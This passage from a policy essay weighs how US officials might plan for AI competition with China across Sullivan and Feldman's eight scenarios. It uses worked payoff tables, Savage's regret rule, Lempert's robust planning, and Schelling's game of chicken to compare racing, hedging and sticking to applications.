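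Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose a base case, the world they think most likely, and test each proposal against it. Officials should then hedge against the most dangerous worlds, especially the first, even if they think those unlikely. They should ask which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do serious damage if the base case were wrong. Sullivan and Feldman also want a plan ready for each world, and want the intelligence agencies to track movement between worlds. Government may find this difficult. RAND researchers who studied American national security planning identified six obstacles to making it more flexible, including a habit of treating short-term actions separately from long-term strategy.

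The eight worlds also help show when China's intentions matter. In worlds 1 and 2, the United States would consider a wartime mobilisation if China is racing, and develop AI at a measured pace if it is not. In worlds 7 and 8, where AI is bounded and easy to copy, Sullivan and Feldman recommend much the same thing in either case, which is to spread American systems abroad before Chinese ones take hold. The loss of 100 in the first table, for a United States that sticks to applications while China races, fits world 1. In world 7 that loss might be only 10, and applications alone would then be the best of the three policies at every probability of a Chinese race. Learning that copying will stay easy and progress will level off would therefore help American policy as much as learning Xi's intentions.

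The three questions are not independent, though. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI is heading for superintelligence, a 40 percent chance that copying is hard, and a 40 percent chance that China races. If these were independent, the chance of world 1 would be 8 percent. But China is more likely to race if superintelligence looks achievable. If the chance of a race is 60 percent when AI is heading for superintelligence and 20 percent otherwise, its overall chance is still 40 percent, but the chance of world 1 rises to 12 percent. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. The success of American laboratories could therefore turn world 2, in which the United States leads comfortably, into world 1.

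The three questions leave out private companies. In *The AI Balance of Power*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal observes that a few American firms hold most of the knowledge of how to build the best models, and that governments may be unprepared for what those firms achieve. He wants American strategy to allow for uncertainty about how AI power will be distributed among companies as well as states. Adding a fourth question, whether Washington can direct American AI laboratories, would double the number of worlds to sixteen. Sullivan and Feldman expect officials to add such questions, but a table with sixteen rows is hard to use in a meeting, which is one reason to use a computer.

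### Whose numbers, and whose move

Every result above depends on numbers someone has to choose. Suppose an official thinks a Chinese race would be ten times as harmful as the first table assumes, whatever the United States did. The three losses in the column for a Chinese race become 200, 1,000 and 400. The hedge is now best only when the chance that China races is between about 2 and 17 percent. An estimate of "unlikely" would therefore justify racing, and Savage's rule would also favor it. As with the simpler decision whether to prepare at all, the size of the loss matters as much as the odds.

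Lempert and colleagues note that Savage's rule can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters, and that a participant can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight a future deserves. Adding a policy that nobody wants can also change which policy the rule picks. If the first table also included an enormous sprint that *gains* 20 if China races and loses 70 if it does not, the sprint's largest regret would be 70. But because the sprint does better than the other policies if China races, the hedge's largest regret would rise from 20 to 60, while the ordinary race's would stay at 50. The rule would then pick the ordinary race, although neither its losses nor the hedge's had changed. Comparing average losses avoids this problem but requires a probability that China will race.

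The most serious limitation of these tables is that China's decision doesn't depend on what the United States does. Lempert and colleagues treat uncertain facts as outside the planner's control, although they recommend testing a policy against many ways that other people might behave. Beijing would be watching the American hedge and might respond to it. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of a Chinese race if the United States sticks to applications, which then lose 25 on average. If hedging leaves that chance unchanged, the hedge loses 17.5 on average and is clearly better. If the preparations frighten Beijing enough to raise the chance to 50 percent, the hedge also loses 25, and above 50 percent it does worse than sticking to applications.

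A race could also become less likely if Chinese leaders saw that the United States could surge within months and concluded that a secret sprint would gain them little. The risk of provoking Beijing comes mainly from plans to merge the American laboratories, since stronger hospitals and power grids do not threaten China.

A rival can also exploit the signposts. Beijing could keep its clusters just below any size it knew would set off an American surge, as a state can with treaty limits, or it could raise repeated false alarms, as Egypt did in 1973. Keeping the thresholds secret would make them harder to evade, but Chinese leaders could then provoke a surge by accident.

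Giving up flexibility can also be an advantage. Thomas Schelling described the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly cannot swerve has an advantage, and Lempert and colleagues cite this as a case in which an inflexible strategy may win concessions. Advocates of an American sprint could say that a public, irreversible commitment would persuade China not to compete. But the tactic fails if the other driver is equally committed, and a Chinese leadership that saw Washington rule out stopping would have strong reason to make the same commitment.
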